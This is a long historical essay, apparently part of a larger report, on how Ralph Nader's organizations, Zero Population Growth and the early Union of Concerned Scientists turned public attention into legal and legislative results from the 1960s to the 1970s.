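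Nader kept working in much the same way for the next three years. Bollier credits his findings with helping to bring about federal laws on meat, poultry, gas pipelines, radiation from television sets and X-rays, and coal mines. Congress passed most of them before he had a permanent organization. Other causes contributed too, and the explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968 probably did at least as much as Nader to bring about the coal law. Still, a famous and persistent individual could evidently advance a lot of legislation without a group, at least while Congress was receptive.

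### How fame became a network

Nader's organizations grew out of a summer project. In June 1968 he recruited seven law students as volunteers to investigate the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive advertising and unfair business practices. They interviewed its staff, and in January 1969 they published a report describing an agency full of cronyism and idleness. The commission reorganized its headquarters and field offices afterwards. Reporters called the students "Nader's Raiders", and thousands more applied to join.

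Nader then set up a permanent organization for this work, the Center for Study of Responsive Law, with money from several foundations. Bollier dates it to the summer of 1969, while other accounts say 1968. More groups soon followed.

| Group | Started | Early money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Study of Responsive Law | 1968 or 1969 | Foundation grants | Investigations of agencies and industries, which it published as books |
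| Center for Auto Safety | 1970 | Consumers Union and Nader | Complaints, petitions and lawsuits about cars |
| Public Interest Research Group, in Washington | 1970 | Nader | Legal projects by a small staff of lawyers |
| State Public Interest Research Groups | From 1971 | Student fees | Research and lobbying in the states |
| Public Citizen | 1971 | Small donations, largely by mail | Lobbying, lawsuits and health research |

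GM paid for part of this expansion. In November 1966 Nader sued the company for $26 million over the spying, and in August 1970 it settled for $425,000 without admitting guilt. He put the money into his groups. The Washington research group employed 13 lawyers at $4,500 a year each, so the settlement would have covered their pay for about seven years, before deducting Nader's legal fees. But the foundations had paid for the first center before GM settled, so the network would probably have existed without the company's money, on a smaller scale.

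Cheap labour mattered as much as cash. In the second summer the center had 30,000 applicants for 200 places, which paid $150 to $300 a month. The students got their own bylines, spoke at their own press conferences and left with expertise and a reputation. Olson thought large groups needed private rewards like a byline on a famous report, and Nader could offer nothing similar to the readers of his book.

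The center also produced risk books, reversing the usual order in which a book leads to an organization. *Unsafe at Any Speed* had helped make the network possible, and the network's own books covered air pollution, food additives, water pollution, nursing homes and pesticides. The first four reports together sold more than 450,000 copies, and the Raiders had finished seventeen books by 1972. Each one gave the staff another reason to testify and call reporters.

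The state research groups had a steadier source of income. Where a campus voted for it, the university collected a small fee for the group along with tuition, and students who objected could usually get their money back. This resembled the union shop in Olson's theory, because avoiding the payment took more effort than making it. The groups eventually spread to 23 states, according to *Unsafe At Any Speed – Fiftieth Anniversary* (2015), a page on Nader's website.

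Public Citizen was the closest Nader's network came to a membership organization. Nader asked the public for small donations, mainly by direct mail, and millions of people already trusted his name. He registered Public Citizen as a 501(c)(4) group, which left it free to lobby. It soon had a Health Research Group, a Litigation Group that took cases as far as the Supreme Court, and a lobbying arm called Congress Watch. *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026) cites the biographer Justin Martin's estimate that more than 1,000 people were working for Nader by 1972. Many of them must have been students who stayed only a short time.

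Nader preferred small, slightly chaotic groups with high turnover. On the Niskanen Center's podcast, Sabin described him as an "organizational entrepreneur" whose style suited the movement less and less as advocacy became a career with benefits packages. But many of the groups continued after he stopped controlling them. The Center for Auto Safety became wholly independent, and Clarence Ditlow, a lawyer and engineer, ran it for more than forty years.

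### Watching the car safety agency

The 1966 law created an agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to write standards for new cars and deal with defects. Its early years showed why someone might want to watch it. On January 31, 1967, it issued its first 19 standards, which included ones for laminated windshields, collapsible steering columns and seat belts. Henry Ford II said some of the proposals would force his company to close. The agency made changes that manufacturers had requested, and Nader accused it of giving in.

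GM then argued that shoulder belts could be dangerous because unbelted passengers in the back might fly forward and hit the heads of people held in place by belts in front. The agency's first head, William Haddon, delayed the standard and asked for evidence from around the world. Volvo, which had fitted shoulder belts since 1959, replied that it had found no such injury in its crash records, and Haddon reinstated the rule. President Nixon dismissed him in February 1969, and the new administration stopped the agency's public crash tests. This account comes from the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), whose lead author, Joan Claybrook, was Haddon's special assistant. Nader had recommended her for the job, which gave him an ally in the agency before he had an organization of his own.

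In its early days, the Center for Auto Safety received about 350 letters a week from car owners. The staff sorted them for patterns that might indicate a defect and that no individual driver could have seen. They reported their findings to the agency, petitioned for new standards and sued to obtain recalls. Congress gave the center more leverage in 1974 by requiring manufacturers to repair safety defects free of charge. The original act had only required them to notify owners.

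The center helped bring about the best-known recall of the period, but the recall also needed a magazine exposé and a sympathetic official. In 1974 the center petitioned the agency over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The agency decided that it did not have enough evidence to act. In August 1977 *Mother Jones* published its exposé of the Pinto, and Nader joined the author at a press conference in Washington. Claybrook was by then running the agency under President Carter, and it opened an investigation almost immediately. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978, four years after the petition. The agency had identified 27 deaths in such fires, far fewer than the 500 or more that the magazine had estimated.

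### Airbags and the State Farm ruling

The fight over airbags lasted more than twenty years. Most drivers in the 1960s did not wear their seat belts, so the agency wanted "passive restraints", devices that protect people without their having to do anything. The main candidates were the airbag and a belt that closes by itself. In 1969 the agency's staff could not get a meeting with Nixon's Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, so they invited him to an advisory council and showed him what airbags could do. He told them to make the devices compulsory. The agency proposed a rule that year and later required full passive protection in new cars by 1975. GM's president, Edward Cole, also believed in airbags and had them fitted to some 1974 models.

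The rule then depended on who was in office. President Ford's Secretary of Transportation suspended it in 1976. Carter's appointees restored it in 1977, with a phase-in to begin with 1982 models. The agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Nader publicly called on Claybrook, his former colleague, to resign over the delay. Congress could have blocked the rule but didn't. In October 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled it before it had applied to any cars.

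The agency cancelled the rule because car makers now planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which drivers could detach. If drivers detached them, the rule might save few lives while costing about a billion dollars a year.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that this reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious". All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also faulted it for assuming, without evidence, that drivers would leave the belts unfastened. The Court noted that the car industry had fought "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade, and that the industry's defeat was no reason to cancel the rule. The ruling meant that an agency must justify repealing a regulation about as carefully as issuing one. It became one of the main protections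 against quiet repeals of safety rules, although the agency could still try again to repeal this one.

Insurers, rather than an advocacy organization, won the lawsuit defending the airbag rule. The plaintiffs were State Farm, the country's largest car insurance company, and a trade association of insurers. Crashes cost insurers money, so they stood to gain enough from a win to justify paying for years of litigation, and they could afford it. Nader's network had already done a great deal for airbags, including supplying the official who ran the agency when it restored the rule.

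The dispute continued after the case. In 1984 the Reagan administration issued a new rule that would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear belts. Too few states did, so the rule took effect. In 1991 Congress required airbags in every new car by a deadline later in the decade.

### The Freedom of Information Act

The Raiders depended on government documents, so the Freedom of Information Act mattered to their work. Congress passed it in 1966 to let anyone request federal records, but officials could delay for months, charge high fees or withhold a whole file because one page was confidential. Nader described these tactics in a 1970 law review article.

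Nader's network then went to court over government records that agencies withheld. Robert Vaughn, a law professor working with Nader, wanted the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff, and a lawyer from the network's Freedom of Information Clearinghouse represented him. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency must itemize the documents it withholds and justify withholding each one. Before this, a person who wanted a document had to argue for its release without knowing what it contained.

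In 1974 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act. The amendments gave agencies ten working days to first answer a request, limited fees, and let judges examine classified documents to decide whether the secrecy was justified. They also let courts order the government to pay the legal costs of people who sued for records and won. President Ford vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him that November by 371 to 31 in the House and 65 to 27 in the Senate. Press organizations had also wanted the changes, and the Watergate scandal had made secrecy unpopular, so Nader's people were one influence among several.

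The amendments to the Freedom of Information Act made follow-through easier for everyone, including the industries Nader was fighting. *Beyond “Big Government”*, a Michigan Law Review essay on Sabin's book, cites research by the law professor Margaret Kwoka that found for-profit companies frequently used the act to get commercially valuable information.

### The defeat of 1978

By 1977 the network had money, lawyers, lobbyists and former colleagues in the Carter administration, and it used them to press for a bill to create a federal office that would represent consumers. Nader called the bill the most important consumer issue of the decade. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 747*, the office could have taken part in other agencies' proceedings on behalf of consumers, represented them in court, collected complaints and published information. It would not have been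 a regulator. In effect, it would have used public funds to do much of what Nader's groups were doing with donations and underpaid graduates.

The House rejected the bill on February 8, 1978 by 227 votes to 189, although President Carter wanted to sign it. The defeat surprised people who remembered the House passing earlier versions. According to a 1977 paper by The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the House had passed one by 344 to 44 in the Congress of 1971–72, but opponents stopped it with a filibuster in the Senate. In 1975 both chambers passed versions, the House by only 208 to 199, and the bill died because President Ford was going to veto it.

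In his column *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader blamed business money for the loss. He wrote that House members had told him they liked the bill but could not risk alienating business donors. Representative Charles Bennett of Florida had voted for stronger versions in 1971, 1974 and 1975, but he voted no in 1978. According to Nader, Bennett said he did not want "Chamber of Commerce types" challenging him in a primary. Nader was not a neutral witness to these conversations, but Bennett's change of vote is a matter of record.

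The historian Benjamin Waterhouse also emphasizes the role of business, but gives more weight to its organization than to its donations. Endeavors' *Lobbying America*, a profile of his research, describes how the three leading business lobbies ran a joint national campaign of letters, advertisements, opinion pieces and visits to legislators. Waterhouse calls the bill's defeat "a sea change in politics". Companies had been slow to respond to Nader in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s they had copied some of his methods and had far more money to spend on them.

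Carter (1977), in *Consumer Agency Legislation*, offered a more cynical explanation while the bill was still pending. He said Congress had been readier to support it when a president was promising a veto, because members could please consumer groups with a vote that would never cost business anything. This probably explains some of the lost support, but most of the drop had come by 1975, when a veto was still certain. Some members simply disliked the idea. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat who voted no, said in a press release that he was reluctant to pay for another bureaucracy to do what existing agencies should already be doing (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978).

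Daugherty writes that many people blamed Nader himself, faulting his refusal to compromise and his public attacks on members of Congress who he thought were not doing enough, and that Martin calls the defeat his Waterloo. The charge about compromise needs some qualification, because the 1978 bill was weaker than the versions of the early 1970s, and its supporters had agreed that the office would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. The attacks on members are a more plausible cause. During the campaign, Nader threatened to work personally against representatives who gave in to business, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*.

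In September 1977 the network's supporters were sending nickels to wavering representatives, because Nader had worked out that the agency would cost each American about five cents. Mark Green, who was helping to lead the campaign, gave the most useful explanation for judging advocacy organizations when he admitted to The Harvard Crimson that they had "never gone into the districts in a systematic political way". The Chamber of Commerce had local business people in every district, and a representative could expect them to remember the vote. Nader had a coalition of 95 organizations, a donor list, favourable polls and the approval of three-quarters of the public, but very few voters who would choose a candidate on this issue.

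This weakness mattered less in the network's other work, because a judge can decide whether an agency has broken the law, and an official can assess a well-documented petition, without knowing how many voters care. Still, Sabin said on the Niskanen Center's podcast that several founders of public interest law groups he interviewed thought they had made a misstep by becoming Washington insiders instead of building political power.

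### Did the groups weaken trust in government?

Sabin's *Public Citizens* (2021) argues that liberals contributed to the decline of American faith in active government, which historians usually attribute to conservatives and Ronald Reagan. Sabin argues that Nader and his allies did so with particular effect. For more than a decade, they wrote that industries had captured the agencies meant to regulate them.

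In the interview *Who Killed Big Government?* (Sabin and Surowiecki, 2021), Sabin describes the resulting tension. The movement wanted government to protect people from pollution and dangerous products, so it helped pass laws that gave agencies more power. But because it distrusted the agencies, it wrote strict mandates that left officials little discretion. When Carter tried to make regulation cheaper and more flexible, the movement attacked him as well. Sabin thinks Nader considered this strategy safe because Democrats held huge majorities in Congress and nobody expected them to lose power. In a passage quoted in a Tocqueville 21 review, he writes that the advocates judged officials against an ideal instead of against what political compromise allowed.

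Sabin reports that about 90% of the legal actions by leading environmental law groups in the early 1970s were against government agencies. That may be weaker evidence of their attitude to government than it seems, because American law gives private groups a fairly clear way to challenge an agency's decision and few ways to sue a polluter directly. A group that wanted less DDT therefore had to sue the Department of Agriculture. Sabin also cites better evidence of intent, internal documents from the Ford Foundation, which funded many of these groups. The documents describe a need for an outside force to hold government to account.

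The Michigan reviewer replies that Nader's campaigns nearly always made government bigger. The Raiders accused the Federal Trade Commission of idleness and asked for it to have a larger staff to investigate companies. They ridiculed the federal air pollution programme and got stricter regulation. Reagan campaigned against the agencies and rules that the Raiders had helped to create, so it seems odd to count them among his helpers. Sabin accepts that the two sides wanted opposite things but claims that the public heard the same complaint from both.

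Others explain the distrust of government differently. A reviewer in The New Republic argued that people listened to Nader because liberal government had already let them down, above all in Vietnam. Amy Fried, a political scientist who appeared with Sabin on the Niskanen Center's podcast, blames Republican leaders. She argues that they deliberately encouraged distrust for decades because it helped them win elections and build organizations.

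Nader may have deepened a general loss of faith in large institutions, but nobody has measured how much. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running university survey, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 62% in 1968. The Raiders published their first report in January 1969, so they cannot have caused that part of the decline. Trust fell much further afterwards, to 36% in 1974, but those years included Watergate as well as Nader's fame. Confidence in business also fell. The New York Review of Books reported in the 1970s that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in major companies had dropped from 58% in 1966 to 29% in 1972.

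Sabin's argument about the legal tools these groups left behind is stronger. Public interest lawyers turned the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, into a way to challenge those projects in court. Their opponents, and anyone else who can pay a lawyer, can use it just as easily. The Michigan reviewer gives the example of New York's plan to charge drivers for entering the busiest parts of Manhattan, which was meant to cut emissions and pay for public transport. In 2021 the transit authority announced that the environmental review alone would take about sixteen months.

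## What did Zero Population Growth win with the readers of The Population Bomb?

Zero Population Growth (ZPG) had about 37,000 members three years after Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, but it got little from Congress. The main law of the period, the federal family planning act of December 1970, would probably have passed without the group. Congress never adopted ZPG's central demand, a national policy of ending population growth. By 1975 the group had lost two-thirds of its members.

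### From readers to members

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published the book in 1968 and hoped it would do for population what *Silent Spring* had done for pollution. It ended by urging readers to write to government officials and church leaders, start action groups and win over their friends, according to *Zero Population Growth* (Snell, 2003), a student history based partly on an interview with an early member. Richard Bowers, a Connecticut lawyer, was particularly interested, and SourceWatch's *Population Connection* credits him with suggesting an organization. Bowers, Ehrlich and Charles Remington, a Yale professor, founded Zero Population Growth before the end of 1968. Nader started an organization about three years after his book, and Carson never started one.

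Much of ZPG's recruiting happened through television. TIME's *Here's When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016) recounts that Ehrlich appeared several times on *The Tonight Show* and that the book sold some 2 million copies. By 1970 ZPG had more than 100 chapters, many of them at universities, and most of the young campaigners pledged to have no more than two children. The group handed out bumper stickers with slogans like "The pill in time saves nine!", and the folk singer Pete Seeger recorded a public service announcement asking people to stop at two. The first Earth Day, which drew 20 million Americans in April 1970, presumably also helped ZPG recruit.

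Any ten ZPG members could apply to start a chapter, and the national office approved almost every application, according to *Group Size and Contributions to Collective Action*, Tillock's 1976 sociology dissertation about the group. The office sent each chapter part of its members' dues but had no power over it, so chapters chose their own officers and policies. PauseAI has since built up local groups in a similar way.

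Zero Population Growth's membership rose from a few hundred to a peak of 37,000 in 1971, then fell to 12,269 by August 1975, when 31 of its 95 chapters were inactive. The group's anniversary history, *Zero Population Growth* (1998), puts the peak at more than 35,000. Fendley's dissertation *Countdown to Zero*, which draws on interviews with former members, finds that popular enthusiasm for zero growth had waned by the late 1970s. The organization recovered and had over 55,000 members in 1998.

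Most members did little beyond paying their dues. Larry Barnett, who surveyed them in 1970 and 1971, found that only 5 to 10% were active in chapters. Almost half were students. Members were better educated and richer than the general public, and fewer than 1% belonged to a minority group. Since 43% also belonged to another environmental organization, ZPG seems to have recruited many people who were already joiners.

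Even with a famous author recruiting for it, ZPG had only about one member for every 54 copies of the book at its peak, which is roughly what the free-rider problem would lead one to expect. Tillock used the group to test more directly Olson's claim that large groups, unlike small ones, depend on side benefits for members. She sent questionnaires to 369 members and got 323 usable replies. Fewer than half of her tests supported Olson. Whatever the size of their chapter, members mostly said they belonged because they wanted to stop population growth, and many saw it as a moral matter. They also valued the information ZPG sent them, but she found this hard to separate from the cause. She surveyed only people who were still members after most had left, so she learned more about committed members than about readers who never joined.

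### What the group asked for

In its first newsletter, ZPG promised to "actively attempt to influence legislation" in Congress and the states. Bill Ryerson, who founded its first campus chapter, told Snell that the group lobbied a great deal in its early days, and it worked alongside Planned Parenthood, the National Organization for Women and the American Civil Liberties Union. ZPG moved its headquarters from California to Washington in 1974, partly to make lobbying easier, but by then Congress had largely lost interest in population.

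By the mid-1970s its demands went well beyond contraception.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Birth control for everyone who wants it | In 1970 Congress funded family planning clinics and voted to stop treating contraceptives as obscene. In 1972 the Supreme Court extended the right to use them to unmarried people. |
| Legal abortion | The Supreme Court legalized it nationally in 1973 and reversed itself in 2022. |
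| No tax deduction for each child | Congress kept the deduction. |
| An end to US population growth by 1990, by voluntary means | A Senate committee shelved a resolution on stabilizing the population in 1971. |
| Stricter control of immigration | By 2003 the group took no position on immigration. |

ZPG may have had its greatest effect on abortion, and mostly outside Congress. It endorsed the repeal of abortion restrictions in 1969. *Kick That Population Commission in the Ass* (Hoff 2010) draws on the group's own files, which describe it busing supporters to state hearings and taking the lead in several lawsuits that helped loosen state abortion laws. Hoff, a historian, warns that the files undoubtedly inflate ZPG's importance. The same caution applies to its influence on the 1970 vote to rewrite the Comstock laws, the 1873 anti-obscenity statutes that had banned mailing contraceptives, because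 the evidence comes from ZPG's anniversary history and from Ryerson.

### Who was responsible for Title X?

The Family Planning Services and Population Research Act, which Nixon signed in December 1970, created Title X. This programme gives federal grants to clinics that provide family planning, mainly to people on low incomes. The act also expanded research on population and set up two offices in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

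Most of these ideas were older than ZPG. The federal government had begun paying for family planning in the mid-1960s, as part of the War on Poverty. In November 1968, at about the time Bowers, Remington and Ehrlich were setting up their group, a committee convened by President Johnson recommended expanding family planning and population research. In July 1969, when ZPG was less than a year old, Nixon called population growth "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny" in a special message to Congress. According to Hoff, the 1970 act included most of what Nixon requested.

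Nixon was also competing with Democrats in Congress. That same month, a White House aide wrote that one reason to promise more family planning was "to seize the initiative from Senator Tydings". Several senators were pressing the issue, including Joseph Tydings of Maryland; Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the relevant committee; and Jacob Javits, its senior Republican. Representative George H. W. Bush, the future president, supported family planning so strongly that he was nicknamed "Rubbers", according to *The Reporter* (2008), the magazine of Population Connection, as ZPG is now called. Because Nixon and his opponents both wanted credit for expanding family planning, lobbyists had little persuading left to do.

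Planned Parenthood has a better claim to credit for the law than ZPG. It had run birth control clinics for decades, could expect grants under the law, and in 1968 had set up a research centre, later the Guttmacher Institute, to plan family planning programmes. It is hard to tell how many votes Planned Parenthood changed, because both parties already favoured the idea.

Title X was also a poor match for the book. According to Snell, Ehrlich had dismissed family planning as useless for controlling population because it let couples decide how many children to have. ZPG wanted everyone to have access to contraception, but it mainly urged white middle-class Americans, who used the most resources, to choose smaller families. Title X mostly helped poorer women avoid unwanted pregnancies. Even if the programme worked perfectly, the population would keep growing if couples wanted three children.

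ZPG probably made the law's passage a little more certain by adding to public concern during 1970. It had more work to do afterwards, because Congress consistently gave the programme less money than planned. In 1978 the group used its newsletter to celebrate a 50% increase in family planning funds and 12% more for population programmes abroad. In 1998 it reported another $12 million for Title X and the defeat of a proposal to make clinics involve parents before treating minors, but it credited the Senate and the White House with stopping the proposal.

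### The population commission and the failed resolution

In his 1969 message, Nixon also proposed a Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, which Congress created in March 1970. The White House had political reasons for wanting the commission. A staff member wrote that it would absorb "much of the political animosity that 'population' creates", and Nixon's advisers thought it would give him an advantage on the issue.

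Representative Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat, had a bill that would have gone further by making population stabilization a national goal. He told a House hearing in November 1969 that he would prefer that, but would settle for the commission because the president had taken the lead. This was an early sign that the commission would give supporters of ZPG's cause something to agree on while putting off the question of a national goal for two years.

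Meanwhile, on June 2, 1971, Senators Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, and Robert Taft Jr., an Ohio Republican, introduced a resolution declaring that the United States should stabilize its population by voluntary means. It had 26 co-sponsors, about a quarter of the Senate, and a subcommittee held five days of hearings. On November 23, when ZPG was near its peak membership, the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee decided not to consider the resolution that year. Hoff cites a National Journal report that members were afraid of upsetting Catholics.

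The commission, under John D. Rockefeller III, finished its work in March 1972. Its members included business leaders, a labour leader, a Catholic scholar, a housewife and two college students. They concluded that preventing unwanted births would be almost enough to stabilize the population. This disappointed the more radical activists, who thought the problem was that Americans wanted too many children. The commission also called for legal abortion. It could not agree on immigration, so it recommended keeping the level unchanged.

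Rockefeller had hoped to publish the report in three parts so that no single finding would dominate the news. The White House pressed for one volume, then put off meeting the commission's members. On May 5, 1972, Nixon publicly rejected the call for legal abortion and opposed giving contraceptives freely to minors. Hoff's encyclopedia entry *Zero Population Growth* attributes his position to his personal disapproval of abortion and his effort to win over Catholics and cultural conservatives in an election year. A task force from several White House offices later looked at the report, but Congress never adopted a stabilization policy. ZPG was still asking for one in 1988, when it testified for a bill with that aim.

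### Why did the group win so little from Congress?

Business opposition helped defeat Nader's consumer agency, but it does not explain ZPG's failure. According to Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, the movement met no serious opposition in 1970, and Hoff found that companies never organized against it. The usual explanation is that the problem seemed to solve itself. The average number of children per American woman fell from 3.4 in the early 1960s to 1.8 in 1975. In 1972 it dropped below replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady over the long run. Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote in ZPG's magazine in 2008 that many Americans then decided the crisis was over.

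Falling birth rates explain the loss of members fairly well, but they came too late to explain the defeats in Washington. The Senate committee shelved the resolution in November 1971, and Nixon rejected the commission's advice in May 1972, before the country had recorded a full year of births below replacement. In late 1969 his own officials were telling Congress to expect another period of rapid growth. Falling birth rates better explain why nobody managed to revive the proposals later.

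ZPG may have helped lower the birth rate, which was its aim, without a law. But the rate had been dropping for about a decade before the group existed, the pill had been on sale since 1960, and more women were taking jobs. The Ehrlichs credit feminism and women's work as well as ZPG's campaigning. In 1972 TIME found it unclear how much credit the group could take, and nobody seems to have settled the question since.

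Abortion fits the dates better. Pope Paul VI had reaffirmed the Catholic ban on contraception in 1968, and the fight over state abortion laws gave Catholic leaders a further reason to oppose population policy. ZPG came out in favor of legal abortion in 1969. This helped it find allies in the women's movement but, as Tillock observed, drove off some people who wanted slower population growth and could not accept abortion. Politicians also had more votes to lose among Catholics, who numbered in the millions, than among ZPG's 37,000 members, nearly half of whom were students and many too young to vote in federal elections before 1971.

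The charge of coercion had some basis in the book. Ehrlich favoured government intervention to bring births down, and a small but vocal minority of activists wanted compulsory sterilization for women who already had a certain number of children. Most ZPG members disagreed. Barnett found that they did not generally support government limits on family size, and only about half wanted taxes to penalize large families. But the public may not have noticed the difference. Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis argue in *Malthus at the Movies* (2018) that nobody can fully understand the movement without considering how popular films portrayed it. One film, *Z.P.G.* (1972), shared the group's initials. In it, a government bans births for thirty years and condemns a couple who secretly have a child.

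Some Black leaders called federal family planning programmes "genocide". Others voiced similar worries in milder words, such as the president of the New York Urban Coalition, who wrote in 1971 that population control would be aimed first at "those groups with the least power". In an encyclopedia entry, Hoff judges the charge that the movement mainly wanted to limit minority births to be mostly unfair, and ZPG did direct its early message at the white middle class. But ZPG had so few minority members that it was badly placed to answer the charge. Ehrlich conceded in 2018 that his book had needed "explicit countering of racism" and more on women's rights, according to *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich’s legacy* (Nater, 2026). ZPG probably lost more allies over these charges in the long run than votes in 1971, when the senators said their worry was Catholics.

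The failed famine forecasts also mattered mainly later. Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation for the 1970s and 1980s, so nobody could have known in 1971 that he was wrong. He eventually acknowledged that his scenarios were far off, and said the agricultural scientists he had consulted did not foresee how much crop yields would rise. The resolution was about American population growth anyway, and its supporters could argue for it on environmental grounds.

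ZPG also lacked a law it could enforce in court, as the Environmental Defense Fund had with the pesticide law and Nader's lawyers had with the car safety law. No statute required anyone to slow population growth, so ZPG had little to sue over except contraception and abortion, where it could appeal to constitutional rights. It needed Congress to act first, and its small membership of students and professionals had the least influence there.

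### The split over immigration

Once American women were having fewer than two children on average, immigration accounted for a larger share of population growth. ZPG wanted zero growth in the United States, so in the mid-1970s it began calling for tighter control of both legal and illegal immigration. John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor and one of ZPG's leaders, wanted it to focus much more on immigration. He founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform in 1979 and later became notorious for his ties to white nationalists.

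ZPG, by contrast, took no position on immigration, Snell reported in 2003, although she considered it the most obvious pressure on the country's growth. Hoff's encyclopedia entry describes a similar retreat by environmental groups, which largely gave up on zero growth because people had come to associate it with hostility to immigrants. Restrictionists still hold this against ZPG. Negative Population Growth, a group that wants less immigration, argues that families who had fewer children for the country's sake did not account for mass immigration (NPG 2025).

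Campaigning against immigration would have lost ZPG its allies on the left and lent support to people like Tanton. Keeping quiet left it without an answer to the main remaining source of growth, which the commission had also avoided in 1972. Charles Westoff, a member of the commission's staff, had pointed out that the country could reach zero growth almost as fast without cutting immigration if women averaged 2.0 children instead of 2.1. But by the time ZPG was choosing, the average was already below 2.0, and the population was still growing because the baby boomers were having children of their own.

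The split came too late to have caused the defeats of 1971 and 1972, but it may help explain why the group never regained its early influence, even though it regained its members.

### What Population Connection defends now

ZPG renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. Starkey (2017), in *Whatever Happened to “ZPG?”*, traces the change to a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, after which family planning advocates largely rejected population targets and argued from women's health and rights. The name Zero Population Growth sounded like such a target. The group now works mainly on education and on defending family planning. It began training teachers in 1975 and trained a record 13,000 in 2007. Population Connection (2025) describes its school programme as the only one of its kind left in the country. The group still has more than 30,000 members by its own count.

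Much of its lobbying concerns foreign aid. Since 1984, Republican presidents have barred American family planning money from foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion, and Democratic presidents have lifted the rule. Population Connection campaigns against the rule, so it has spent decades trying to protect an aid programme that predates the group.

Title X is under pressure too, although Congress has not repealed it. Resnick's *Trump Administration Shifts Pregnancy-Prevention Program to Promote Childbearing* (2026) reports that the programme has prevented almost 20 million unintended pregnancies since 1970 and that officials are redirecting it. Washington's *The Trump Administration Is Overhauling Birth Control Access for the Pronatalist Movement* (2026) attributes the change to activists who want Americans to have more children, almost the opposite of what Ehrlich asked of his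 readers. The government has also withheld Title X money from Planned Parenthood clinics, according to KFF's *An Update on Medicaid, Title X and Planned Parenthood* (2026).

Planned Parenthood has sued, alleging that the new grant rules force applicants to align with political priorities that disfavour contraceptives, according to Law360's *Planned Parenthood Sues Feds For Politicized Grant Priorities*. Like the insurers who saved the airbag rule, Planned Parenthood has money at stake, since its clinics have relied on the grants.

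## How did the Union of Concerned Scientists gain influence without a book?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) gained its influence by mastering one technical question, whether a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling would work, and by using public hearings to question the government about it. In the first half of the 1970s it had only 200 to 300 members, less than 1 percent of Zero Population Growth's peak membership, and it had not recruited them through a bestseller. *Three Mile Island*, a history by J. Samuel Walker, describes UCS as the smallest of the national organizations that fought nuclear power and "perhaps the most influential". But UCS needed a famous author's help to get its warnings into the news.

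### From a research strike to reactor safety

In December 1968, two MIT graduate students who wanted a research strike showed Kurt Gottfried, a visiting physicist from Cornell, a statement attacking American foreign policy and the military's use of university research. Gottfried rewrote the statement so that senior professors might sign it, and took it to the MIT physicists Herman Feshbach and Francis Low. He later said it "struck a chord", according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. The Vietnam War was at its height, President Johnson had decided to deploy anti-ballistic missiles, and voters had just elected Nixon.

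On March 4, 1969, many students and professors stopped their research for a day and held a teach-in, though some faculty worked as usual. Physics Today's *In profile* (2009) recounts that the professors' statement, which carried the new group's name, called the misuse of scientific knowledge "a major threat to the existence of mankind". The statement asked for research to move away from weapons and towards environmental and social problems. An open letter played a similar part in 2023, when it inspired PauseAI.

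The group first campaigned against anti-ballistic missiles, which were meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many other scientists also opposed them, so UCS's contribution is hard to isolate. The Senate came within a vote of blocking the system in August 1969, and a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited each side to two sites. Meanwhile, the group's environmental committee investigated how the Massachusetts health department handled air pollution, meat inspection and pesticides, and the department changed some of its practices.

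UCS took up nuclear power when it intervened in the licensing hearing for the Pilgrim reactor near Plymouth, Massachusetts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a public hearing before anyone could build a reactor, and another before it could operate if an interested person requested one. Zero Population Growth had no comparable legal opening. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the hearings, and the same act made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

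Henry Kendall, an MIT particle physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, and Daniel Ford, a former graduate student in economics at Harvard, did most of the organization's work. Science magazine wrote in 1975 that they "in large part, are the UCS". MIT in effect supported the campaign by paying Kendall's salary as a professor, much as other universities had supported the Environmental Defense Fund's first scientists.

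### Why emergency cooling was in doubt

Water carries heat away from the fuel in the core of a typical American reactor. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the reactor would shut down, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel. The fuel could melt unless emergency systems quickly pumped in more water.

The AEC had long assumed that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that it might not do so in the much larger plants that utilities were ordering, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC as regulator. Safety in the worst accidents therefore depended on the emergency cooling. A 1957 study had estimated that an accident in which both the cooling and the containment failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage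 (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

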